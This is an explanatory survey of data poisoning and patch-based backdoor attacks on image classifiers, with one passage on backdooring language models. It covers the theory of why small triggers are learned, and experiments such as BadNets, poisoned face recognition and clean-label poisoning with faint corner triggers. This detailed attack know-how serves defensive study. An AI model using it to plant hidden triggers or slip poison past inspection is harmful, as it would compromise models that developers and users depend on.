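# Data poisoning with patches and other localised perturbations, and how to tell which parts of an input can be trusted

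## Patches, poisoned training data and what makes part of an input untrustworthy

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training examples to make the model misbehave later. The attacker may need to change only a small part of each example, such as a square of a few pixels in the corner of a photograph. A closely related attack leaves the training data alone and adds a small patch, often a printed sticker, to what a trained model sees. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. In both, part of the input becomes unreliable while the rest can still be trusted, and much of the research is about whether a person or a program can tell the parts apart. Most of the work concerns images, though researchers have planted similar patterns in text, speech and software files.

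A classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its output depends on many adjustable parameters. In supervised learning, the developer collects labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over those examples as small as possible. The loss on an example is large when the model gives that example's label a low score. The developer then tests the model on examples kept out of training and, if it gets enough of them right, deploys it on new, unlabelled inputs.

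*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) writes this total as two sums, one over the honest examples and one over the poisoned ones. The split is only for the reader's benefit, since the training algorithm works on a single sum and treats every example in the same way. The model therefore learns the ordinary task from the honest examples and also learns what *BadPatches* (2025) calls a "shortcut association" between the attacker's pattern and the attacker's label.

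### A large change in a small place

An image is a grid of numbers. To paste a patch into it, take a mask m of the same size, with 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 everywhere else, and let p hold the patch's content. The patched image is

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p

where * multiplies the grids pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, x' equals x. Where m is 1, the original value is gone and p stands in its place. Moving the ones within m moves the patch. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, write the formula this way. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, a work on defence, use the same formula with the mask inverted, so that 0 marks the patch, which can confuse anyone reading the two side by side. Their attacker has complete freedom over the content and location of the patch and no power over any pixel outside it.

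Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a 4 by 4 patch covers about 2% of an image. Experiments on larger photographs use similar proportions. For example, the standard trigger of Saha and colleagues measures 30 by 30 pixels and covers 1.8% of a 224 by 224 image.

Most earlier work on fooling classifiers let the attacker change every pixel, but by no more than a small amount ε, which kept the alteration hard to see. Whether such a change is larger than a patch depends on the measure. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 16. Changes across a whole 784-pixel digit can add up to 784 × 16 = 12,544 units, while a 4 by 4 patch can reach at most 16 × 255 = 4,080, so the patch is smaller in total. By Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares), the patch can be more than twice as large, 1,020 against 448, and at any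 single pixel it can be about sixteen times as large.

A defence built for small changes spread across an input gives no assurance against patches. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) made this point when it introduced the patch attack. Many systems run without anyone looking at each input, so an attacker has little reason to hide the patch, and a person who does notice a strange sticker may mistake it for art.

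Patterns planted in training data can also be faint and cover the whole image. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) separates patch-based attacks from whole-image ones, such as blending a faint Hello Kitty picture over an entire photograph. Whole-image attacks leave no region of the input clean, so trying to work out which part to trust doesn't help.

### Triggers and adversarial patches

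At the moment of attack, a trigger and an adversarial patch can both look like a small odd square in an ordinary scene, but they differ in how the model was trained.

To plant a trigger, the attacker chooses a pattern and pastes it into some of the training images. In the simplest version, which dates from the BadNets experiments of 2017, the attacker also relabels those images as the class they want the model to predict. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the example of a yellow sticker and the label "parrot". The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it labels anything with a yellow sticker on it as "parrot". This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The model learns the false rule because it fits the poisoned training data, and the sticker's colour hardly matters because its link to "parrot" comes from training.

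An attacker can make an adversarial patch without access to the training data. They use optimisation on a trained model, or on several similar ones, to search for patch content that pushes the model's output towards the label they want. They have much less choice over the pattern than in data poisoning, because it has to be something the model already responds to.

Brown and colleagues believe that a model trained on clean data responds so strongly to a sticker because of the task it was trained on. A photograph may show several objects, but only one label counts as correct in training, so the network learns to label the most salient item, and an optimised patch can be more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their finding that a picture of a real toaster misled the models much less often than a patch optimised to produce the label "toaster".

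The better way to tell a trigger from an adversarial patch is to check whether somebody altered the model's training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, says the key difference is that one trigger works on any input and in any model poisoned with it. This describes triggers fairly but separates the two attacks poorly, because Brown and colleagues' patch also works on images its makers never saw and, to some degree, on models they did not optimise it against.

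The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker must control. An adversarial patch requires control of the input at run time and some knowledge of the model or a stand-in for it. A backdoor requires control of part of the training data and, later, of the input, because someone has to show the model the trigger. No other attack in NIST's taxonomy requires both. However, an attacker who simply relabels patched images doesn't need to know anything about the model that will be trained on them.

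Attackers differ in how much control they have over training. Guo and colleagues use "full control" for cases where the attacker trains the model, as can happen when a company pays an outside firm to build it. Such an attacker can set the labels and rewrite the loss function, and the customer can only examine the finished model. An attacker with partial control contributes some of the training data, and the victim trains the model. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker with partial control who leaves altered images on the web for others to download.

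The simple version of the attack is likely to fail if the victim also assigns or checks the labels, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" stands out. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) observes that a pattern repeated across many images also stands out. Clean-label attacks avoid the first problem by altering only images whose labels look right. Saha and colleagues avoid both problems by using poisoned images with no visible patch. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 16 units, until the network's internal response to the image resembles its response to a patched image of another class. The attacker keeps the trigger secret until run time.

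NIST says poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world. It lists a few documented cases, none of which involved a patch on an image: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and a batch of near-identical ransomware samples submitted to the VirusTotal scanning service.

The two cases have clear definitions, but it may not be possible to tell from a finished model which one applies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, points out that normal training on clean data produces weaknesses to run-time patches. The programme's evaluators looked for such patches in clean models because they worried that a detector which searches for small patterns with large effects might find a natural one and report it as a planted trigger. NIST describes a similar theoretical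 result, that without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

### The basic measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger or patch that receive the output the attacker wants. When the attacker wants one particular label, Guo and colleagues exclude images that already belong to that class, because the model could classify them correctly without being influenced by the trigger.

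A backdoor attack has to make the trigger work while keeping the model accurate on clean inputs. Saha and colleagues note that a victim who measures poor accuracy will not deploy the model or will change the training data. Clean accuracy is best compared with that of a model trained on the same data without the poison, since 90% may be excellent on one task and a sign of damage on another. An adversarial patch does not change clean accuracy, because the attacker does not modify the model.

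To compare success rates from different experiments, one has to know what each attacker was trying to do. In Xiang and colleagues' formulation, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong answer. Brown and colleagues wanted the classifier to give one chosen label on every image, wherever the patch was placed, which takes a far bigger patch. For contrast, they mention an attack that changed a single pixel in 32-by-32-pixel images, about 0.1% of the area, and fooled the classifier on most of them. That attacker tailored the pixel to each image and accepted any mistake.

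The poisoning rate, the share of training examples the attacker has altered, can hide how heavily a single class is poisoned. Suppose a training set has 60,000 images in ten equal classes, and the attacker alters 600 of them. The poisoning rate is 1%, but if all 600 belong to the same class, as they would in a typical clean-label attack, the attacker has altered 10% of that class's images. Guo and colleagues define a separate rate for each class, which shows this difference.

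### Two ways for part of an input to fail

All these measures are averages over many inputs. Deciding whether to trust one region of one image is a different problem, and a region can be untrustworthy in two different ways.

Part of an input may be untrustworthy because its values no longer reflect what the sensor was measuring. A dead sensor can cause this, and so can an attacker who overwrites pixels in a stored file. A patch replaces whatever the camera recorded there. Losing those pixels is usually harmless in itself when the patch is small. Almost anyone could still easily read a digit if 16 pixels in the corner of the image went grey. Xiang and colleagues base their defence on the observation that classifiers generally still give the right label when a blank mask hides part of the picture.

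The other failure is in the model, which may have learned to give the values a meaning they do not have. When a camera photographs a stop sign with a sticker on it, the pixels record the sticker correctly, and the error is in what the model infers from them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists a class of "semantic" triggers, which are natural attributes or accessories such as a pair of glasses. No check on the camera or the file would find anything wrong with a photograph of somebody wearing glasses. An adversarial patch on a real object also causes this kind of failure, although in that case nobody deliberately trained the model to make the mistake.

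An input that deserves full trust can therefore still produce an untrustworthy output, because bad data may have shaped the network's parameters. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and presents a method for attaching trust scores to a network's predictions. It uses subjective logic to score distrust, which fits systematic faults such as poisoned or mislabelled data, separately from uncertainty, which fits noise or a lack of evidence. A pixel known to lie under a sticker should not get the same score as a pixel from an unknown source.

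### Datasets, examples and features

A whole dataset, a single example or a single feature (one component of an input, such as a pixel or a table column) can be untrustworthy. Ouattara and colleagues distinguish these three levels in *PaTAS* and use a patch to illustrate distrust at the feature level.

Some faults appear only in the dataset as a whole. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 5,200 examples in six classes, where the two smallest classes have 100 examples each and the largest has 2,000. Every example might be accurate and correctly labelled, but the dataset would still be imbalanced. The paper also distinguishes quality from trustworthiness, because a dataset can pass every test of accuracy and completeness and still deserve suspicion if nobody knows where it came from.

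A poisoned digit shows why it matters whether we judge whole examples or parts of them. Suppose an attacker pastes a 4 by 4 patch on a picture of a 3 and labels it 7. The example as a whole is bad because its label is wrong, but 768 of its 784 pixels are unchanged. That hardly matters during training, since anyone who can identify the 600 bad examples in a set of 60,000 can discard them without losing much data. At run time there is only one input, and rejecting it means giving no answer, which may be unacceptable in a moving car. A system that could discount just the 16 patch pixels might still classify the image as a 3.

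Distrusting single features also has limits. In the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned training images have correct labels and a faint alteration spread across the whole picture. The patch appears only at run time, so searching the training set for small bad regions would not reveal the attack.

Evidence about patch attacks, and about which parts of an input can be trusted, comes from several kinds of work. Some mathematical proofs explain why models easily learn a small patch, and others guarantee that no patch up to a given size can change a model's answer, provided their assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments give exact measurements, but only of attacks the experimenters set up themselves. Blind contests test detectors without telling competitors which models are poisoned, and trials with printed patches test whether attacks still work with real cameras, distances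 and lighting. Experiments with trust scores test whether low trust in a few features, or in a model's training data, affects the score of the final prediction.

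## Mathematical results on why a small patch is easily learned

For simple models, mathematics can show whether a model has the capacity to learn the attacker's rule alongside the ordinary task, how strong the trigger must be and how many examples the attacker must alter. The more precise proofs are less general, ranging from one that gives only a yes-or-no answer to one that covers only a single artificial neuron.

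### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, define a patch function as any rule that turns one input into another. They restrict the attacker to patch functions that preserve the true label, so a stop sign with a sticker on it must still be a stop sign. The attacker takes some examples of one class, patches and relabels them, and adds them to the training set. The learner then chooses a classifier from a fixed family to minimise training errors.

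Whether the attack can work depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorisation capacity. For a given true classifier, this is the largest k for which some k separate sets of inputs have the following property: however the two labels are assigned to those sets, some classifier in the family gives every set its assigned label and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. In other words, it is the number of irrelevant rules the family can learn without getting worse at the real task.

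A linear classifier has spare capacity when ordinary data leave some of its weights unconstrained. The classifier multiplies each component of the input by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total gives the label. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with value 0, in nearly every digit, so their weights don't affect the total and the clean examples don't constrain them. If an attacker lights up the corner in some relabelled digits, the learner can give those pixels large weights with the sign of the attacker's label and still classify ordinary digits as before. In general, if inputs have d components but ordinary data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s.

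Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker can reach with a patch function. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k different triggers at once. With a capacity of zero, no attack meets their definition of success. They give the example of linear classifiers on data that fill a solid convex region, where the learner cannot fit the trigger without changing the boundary and misclassifying some ordinary inputs.

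The number of poisoned examples in the proof depends on the complexity of the classifier family and the success rate the attacker wants, not on the number of clean examples. The same few hundred altered images could therefore work whether they make up 1% of the training set or 0.001%. The attacker may not need to study the data, because when the data span far fewer dimensions than the input has, a random direction is a good trigger with high probability.

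The theory also suggests how a defender who knows every patch function the attacker might use could detect poisoning. The defender trains the model on the worst patched version of each example, which requires it to classify every patched 3 as a 3. A poisoned example that labels a patched 3 as a 7 contradicts this requirement, so with enough poison the training loss stays high and reveals the attack. In a trial on MNIST, Manoj and Blum found that this loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. They also prove that, under similar assumptions, filtering out enough poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the trigger. However, knowing the possible patches is a strong assumption, and the training may be computationally infeasible.

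### Strength, direction and the poisoning rate

Memorisation capacity does not measure how strong a trigger has to be. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, bound the error of the poisoned model instead. In their set-up the attacker picks each training example with probability ρ, the poisoning rate, adds a fixed trigger to it and changes its label to the target. Let R be the model's expected error on new data drawn from the same poisoned mixture. Provided the trigger is long enough, they prove that

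error on clean inputs ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C(h/(1 − ρ))^a

error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C(h/ρ)^a

where C and a are constants that depend on how one measures error. The quantity h describes overlap. It is the probability that an ordinary input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured along the trigger's direction, and the bounds use whichever class has the larger value.

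The terms in R follow from averaging. If ρ is 1%, the mixture is 99% clean, so when the average error is R, the error on the clean part is at most about 1.01R. The error on the triggered part could be as high as 100R, because that part is only 1% of the mixture. A low poisoning rate therefore protects clean accuracy but weakens the guarantee that the trigger works.

The other terms shrink as the trigger moves the poisoned examples further from the clean ones, which a longer trigger or a better direction can achieve. For a trigger of given length, the best direction is the one in which the clean data thin out fastest. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, this is the direction of lowest variance. A patch in a corner that hardly changes from image to image moves the examples in a low-variance direction.

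Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's error, on both clean and triggered inputs, shrinks with more data as fast as a clean model's error does. For Gaussian data that vary in every direction, the length of the shortest successful trigger grows with the square root of ln n, where n is the number of training examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million lengthens the trigger by a factor of only 1.4. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length succeeds, which agrees with the free weights on MNIST's black corners. They also trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a square patch in the corner as the trigger. Raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale that ends at 255, raised the trigger's success rate from 87% to 99%.

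Their bounds are uninformative at very small poisoning rates, since R/ρ grows without limit as ρ shrinks, and they left open when an attack with a vanishing rate would succeed. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) takes up this question for the extreme case of a single poisoned example. The attacker draws a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to every clean example, and places one very long input along it. For a linear classifier with n training examples of length at most R (here a length, not an error), the proof requires a poisoned input longer than nτR, where τ is a bound on how closely any clean example lines up with the random direction. With 10,000 examples and τ at 0.2, the poisoned input must be more than 2,000 times as long as the longest clean input.

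No ordinary image file could hold such an example, and a simple check on size would catch it. In experiments that included MNIST and CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with much shorter inputs, but they did not study whether a defender would notice them. They proved that there is no minimum number of poisoned examples if the attacker may make one as strong as necessary.

### Two budget curves

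A stronger trigger can therefore make up for fewer poisoned examples. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate this trade-off for a model small enough to solve exactly. Their "budget curve" gives the smallest trigger strength that achieves a chosen attack success rate for each share of poisoned examples.

The data form two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share π of the cloud at μ (the source class), adds a trigger αv to each example and relabels it as the other class (the target). Here v is a unit vector and α is the trigger's strength. The training set now has three clusters.

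| Cluster | Centre | Share of training set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | μ | (1 − π)/2 | +1 |
| Clean target | −μ | 1/2 | −1 |
| Poisoned | μ + αv | π/2 | −1 |

Because π is a share of the source class alone, the poisoning rate for the whole set is half of it.

The model is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and it assigns an input to the source class if f(x) is positive and to the target class if it is negative. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier with weights w. In the second, u is a direction in the space of inputs, u·x measures how far the input extends along it, and β sets how much the square of that measurement counts. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between f(x) and the label.

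Seddik and Seddik compare two versions of this neuron. In the linear regime, β is zero, which represents "lazy" training, where a network's internal features barely change and only the final weighting is learned. In the feature-learning regime, u is the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger relative to the ordinary noise. This represents a network that adapts its features to its training data, as modern networks do.

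The trigger's strength α affects the output twice, once in training and once at run time. Least squares gives a quantity more weight the more it varies together with the labels. In the linear model, the poisoned examples make up a share proportional to π and are shifted by α along the trigger's direction, so that direction receives a weight proportional to πα. At run time, a triggered input is shifted by α again, which moves the output by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα². To keep this effect constant, α must scale as π to the power −1/2, so if π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger.

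With the squared feature, the poisoned examples differ from the clean ones by α² instead of α. The weight β is then proportional to πα², and a triggered input contributes another α², so the effect on the output is proportional to πα⁴. If π falls by a factor of 100, α⁴ must rise by the same factor to keep the effect constant, which requires a trigger only about 3.2 times stronger. The required strength scales as π^(−1/4).

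The full formulas need two more quantities. S is the distance from the midpoint to either class centre, in units of the ordinary noise, and A is the length of the trigger in the same units. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, as π becomes very small,

attack success rate = Φ(−S + E(1 + 2S²)/S)

where E is πA²/(πA² + 2) in the linear regime and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) in the feature-learning regime. E runs from 0, where the trigger does nothing, towards 1. Setting S to 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, and asking for 90% attack success yields these trigger lengths, in standard deviations of the noise:

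| Share of source class poisoned | Linear regime | Feature-learning regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

Pixel values stop at 255, which limits the strength of a real patch, so a trigger ten times stronger may not exist. An auditor who relied on the linear curve could wrongly conclude that poisoning one example in ten thousand is harmless.

For a fixed α, A is largest in directions where the clean data vary least, so triggers in those directions are the easiest for an attacker to use. In their commentary, Seddik and Seddik mistakenly describe a trigger in a high-variance direction as the easy one, but their formula agrees with Wang and colleagues.

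In both regimes the success rate levels off below 100%, however strong the trigger is. Training pulls the model's average output on poisoned examples towards their label, −1. Once the trigger is strong enough to achieve this, training offsets any extra strength by giving the trigger less weight. Triggered inputs still vary along the line between the two class centres, so a few end up on the source side. For small π the ceiling is Φ(S + 1/S), or 98.5% when S is 1.5. Since S + 1/S is at least 2, the ceiling is at least 97.7%, which is too high to help a defender much.

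### Why clean accuracy hides the attack

Seddik and Seddik prove that, for a given trigger and a small π, the damage to the finished model's performance on clean data is proportional to π² in both regimes. Halving the poison would therefore cut this damage to a quarter.

To first order in π, poisoning leaves overall accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. The poisoned examples shift the model's outputs slightly towards the target label, which pushes some source inputs near the boundary onto the wrong side. The same shift corrects an equal number of misclassified target inputs, because the classes are mirror images of each other. The effect of the new weight on the trigger's direction also cancels, since ordinary noise in that direction is positive as often as it is negative. With S at 1.5 and π at 1%, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on the source class and rises by the same amount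 on the target class.

Testing each class separately would therefore reveal a first-order change in principle, but the change would be hard to recognise. With 10,000 test images per class, chance alone moves each class's measured accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. The proof covers only accuracy tests and is a much weaker result than the cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient test can find.

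Exact cancellation also needs unlimited training data. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study linear models when the number of examples is comparable to the number of input components. They keep the run-time trigger fixed, like a sticker of a given size, and vary the strength of the trigger in the training data. In this setting, clean accuracy is higher when the training trigger is stronger.

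A poisoned example with a weak trigger is nearly an ordinary image with the wrong label, and it weakens what the model learns about the real classes. With a strong trigger, the model can fit the wrong label using the trigger alone. Given unlimited data, a weaker signal would not matter, because the weights would still point in the right direction. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which has a larger effect when the signal is weak. Flynn and colleagues calculate that, for two classes of CIFAR-10, this error accounts for about 20% of the variance in the model's output.

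They also find that attack success peaks at a moderate training strength and then declines. In Seddik and Seddik, the success rate instead rises to its ceiling and stays there, because they use the same trigger strength in training and at run time. In their linear model too, the weight on the trigger's direction rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, but the equally strong run-time trigger makes up for the smaller weight. An attacker limited to a small sticker at run time should therefore not plant the strongest possible trigger. Flynn and colleagues saw both effects in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a 2 by 2 pixel trigger in the corner, averaged over 25 runs. The CIFAR-10 results of Wang and colleagues also fit, since clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93% as they brightened their patch.

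### From Gaussian clouds to pasted patches

Seddik and Seddik checked their budget curves on MNIST (3 against 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers against coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships against birds). The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4 on all three, and clean accuracy barely changed as they added poison. On MNIST, with 1% of the source class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without.

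These checks are weaker than the dataset names suggest, because the models were not trained on real images. For each pair of classes, 10,000 artificial training examples were drawn from Gaussian clouds with the averages and covariance measured from the dataset. The tests therefore show that the formulas hold for a finite sample, but not whether they hold for real images. The trigger was the direction in which the images vary most, which is generally a pattern spread over the whole picture. The tests also left out the most interesting part of the curves, since π never went below 1%. In theory both versions of the neuron have the same clean accuracy, yet the reported figures for MNIST are 97% with feature learning and 85% without, and this gap is unexplained. Something other than the trigger must differ between the two models, and it may account for part of the difference in attack success.

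Seddik and Seddik also report that a neural network needed a weaker trigger with feature learning than with lazy training, at every poisoning level and on all three datasets. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond one neuron, although they do not describe the network.

Fixing u at its ideal value is a fairly minor simplification. When Seddik and Seddik let training choose u, with π at 10%, u's alignment with the ideal direction was 0.95 for a weak trigger and 0.64 for a strong one. The attack success rate stayed within 0.03 of the best any direction could give. By their estimate, the −1/4 curve applies once the alignment exceeds roughly π to the power 1/4, or 0.32 when π is 1%. A random direction in MNIST's 784-pixel space would typically have an alignment of only 0.04, which is why a network with frozen features behaves like the linear model.

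Souly and colleagues (2025) found that backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. Manoj and Blum's theorem fits this finding better than Seddik and Seddik's curve does, because in the theorem a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for a training set of any size. Seddik and Seddik suggest that their curve helps explain the finding, but for a trigger of fixed strength the curve requires a fixed share of poisoned examples, so the number would have to grow with the training set.

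Most of these calculations add the trigger to the input, whereas a sticker replaces what it covers. The two are equivalent in a corner that is always black, but on a varied background, replacement also removes the ordinary variation under the patch, so the poisoned cluster has a different spread from the clean ones. The Gaussian formulas do not cover replacement, but Manoj and Blum's general theorems do, because a patch function can be any rule that preserves the label.

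Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a pasted patch. They divide each image into blocks. One block holds one of K features that reveal the class, and the attacker overwrites a background block with the trigger. A small convolutional network applies the same filters to every block and adds up the responses. Li and Liu leave out noise, assume that the trigger has little in common with the real features, and estimate how long the network takes to learn each pattern.

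The trigger has an advantage because it is identical in every poisoned image, while each of the K real features appears in only one image in K. The network learns the trigger first if the cube of the ratio of its length to a real feature's length is much larger than 1/(ρK), where ρ is again the poisoning rate. With 1% of the images poisoned and ten real features, that threshold is 10, so the trigger has to be well over 2.2 times as long as a feature. With a hundred features the threshold drops to 1, and the network can learn the trigger first even if it is only moderately longer than a feature.

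For a fixed training time, Li and Liu's estimate implies that the trigger's length must scale as the poisoning rate to the power −1/3. Poisoning 100 times fewer images would then require a trigger about 4.6 times longer, a factor between those given by Seddik and Seddik's two results. The power −1/3 comes from the response function that Li and Liu chose for their filters, and the power −1/4 comes from squaring a feature, so neither is likely to hold for neural networks in general.

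## Laboratory experiments on poisoning a model with a patch

*BadNets*, published by Gu, Liu and colleagues in 2017 and in a longer journal version in 2019, introduced the planted patch. The experiments considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network, or who downloads one already trained. The customer specifies the network's architecture (the number and arrangement of its artificial neurons) and checks the finished model's accuracy on examples the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer cannot add a second network to look for the trigger, because the customer would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues tested whether the trainer could fit the hidden rule into the ordinary network's weights.

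### Digits and traffic signs

The researchers started with a small convolutional network that read MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every ordinary image. They added patched copies of some training images, with new labels, and retrained the network, repeating this for all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. In the least successful case, the network gave the attacker's label to 99.91% of patched digits. Across the 90 networks, the error on clean digits was between 0.45% and 0.67%, close to the original network's 0.5%.

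In a harder test, the network had to label every patched digit as the next one up, so a patched 3 became a 4. This required it to recognise the digit and then change the label, because the patch did not indicate any single class. It did so for more than 99% of patched images.

MNIST suited the attack because some pixels are always dark in clean images, so clean data doesn't constrain the weights attached to them, as Manoj and Blum's theory requires. The lowest poisoning rate Gu and colleagues plotted was 10%, or thousands of images. In some cases they also had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

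Gu and colleagues next trained an object detector, which finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They trained it on a collection of 8,612 American images. Near the bottom of some signs they pasted a picture the size of a sticky note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and they relabelled the patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. The poisoned detectors misclassified between 90% and 94% of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues do not report what share of the training images they altered.

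Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honest detector, 89.3% for the one with the yellow-square backdoor and 87.1% for the one with the bomb backdoor. With the bomb backdoor, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Seddik and Seddik's formulas predict a small gain for the target class, so the drop came from something outside their model or from chance, which can't be ruled out with only one detector for each trigger.

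In another version, patched signs of every class received a random wrong label in the training data, and the poisoned detector classified only 1.3% of patched signs correctly. A detector trained without poisoning classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, down from 90.0% without the sticker. A sticker can therefore cause some mistakes without any poisoning, so an experiment needs this comparison to show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

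Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives retraining for a new task. In this scenario, a user downloads the poisoned detector of American signs, keeps the layers that pick out visual features, and retrains the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model built from an unpoisoned detector. On patched signs it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. The backdoor still reduced accuracy after retraining, but it no longer reliably made the model output one chosen label.

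The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before releasing the model. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on patched Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. This attacker edits the trained network directly, which goes well beyond altering data.

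Users at the time had little protection against such a model. Gu and colleagues examined 27 model descriptions in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained networks, and found that 20 had no checksum for verifying the download.

### A few images among hundreds of thousands

An attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset will rarely control 10% of it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model and whose only access to the training data was adding a few images. The victim trained DeepID, a face-recognition network, on about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people.

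The smallest attack used five poisoned images. The researchers chose a photograph of one person, made five copies with faint random noise, and labelled the copies as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the network identified the original photograph and fresh noisy copies as the other person. This backdoor works only for that photograph and its near-duplicates. A trigger that anyone can wear required more poisoned images. After training that included 57 faces with digitally added purple sunglasses, labelled as the target person, the network identified more than 90% of other faces wearing the same sunglasses as the target.

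The 57 poisoned images were about 0.01% of the collection, but all of them carried the target's name. The average person in the collection has roughly 470 pictures, so the poison made up about a tenth of the target's pictures. Each pass through the training data also drew 90 pictures of each person, which keeps that share the same however many other people the collection contains.

The sunglasses can be hard to see in the training images. Chen and colleagues blended them in at 20% strength for training and used them at full strength at run time. Again, 57 images were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

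They also blended a random pattern over whole photographs, varying its strength separately in training and at run time. With 1,154 poisoned images and a run-time strength of 10%, the attack succeeded 45% of the time when the poisoned images carried the pattern at 10% strength, but only 14% of the time when they carried it at 20%. At a run-time strength of 50%, training with the stronger pattern worked at least as well as training with the weaker one. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding that an attacker who can show only a weak trigger should not plant a strong one.

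### Poison with correct labels

Searching a training set for relabelled images can uncover some of them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) planted 100 patched and relabelled images in a training set of 50,000. To find them, they trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to measure how badly each label in the large set fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

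To avoid this, the attacker could patch only pictures that already belong to the target class, such as birds, so that every label is correct. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one class. This is because each training step responds most to the examples the model currently gets wrong. Once the model has learned to classify a clear picture of a bird from the bird itself, which happens early, the picture has little effect on the weights, so the model doesn't learn to rely on the patch.

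An attacker can make the ordinary features of the poisoned pictures less useful for predicting the label without making a person doubt that label. In one method, the attacker uses a separately trained classifier with loss L. Starting from a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the altered picture x' within a distance ε of x that makes L(x', y) as large as possible.

The other method uses a generative network, which turns short lists of numbers, called latent codes, into pictures. The attacker finds codes z₁ and z₂ that reproduce, for example, a bird and a frog, and generates a new picture from the mixture τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₂. If τ is close enough to 1, the result still looks like a bird but is harder for a classifier to recognise. With either method, the attacker then adds the patch and keeps the label "bird". The model can't easily learn the label from the content of these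 pictures, so it comes to rely on the patch.

Turner and colleagues report that both methods produce working backdoors. The poisoned images pass an inspection of their labels, but anyone who looks at the images can still see the patch, as *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out. Turner and colleagues therefore designed a fainter trigger, which raises or lowers the pixel values in a 3 by 3 corner pattern by a set amount instead of replacing them. They also repeated the pattern in all four corners, because many developers randomly crop and mirror their training images, which can remove a patch from a single corner.

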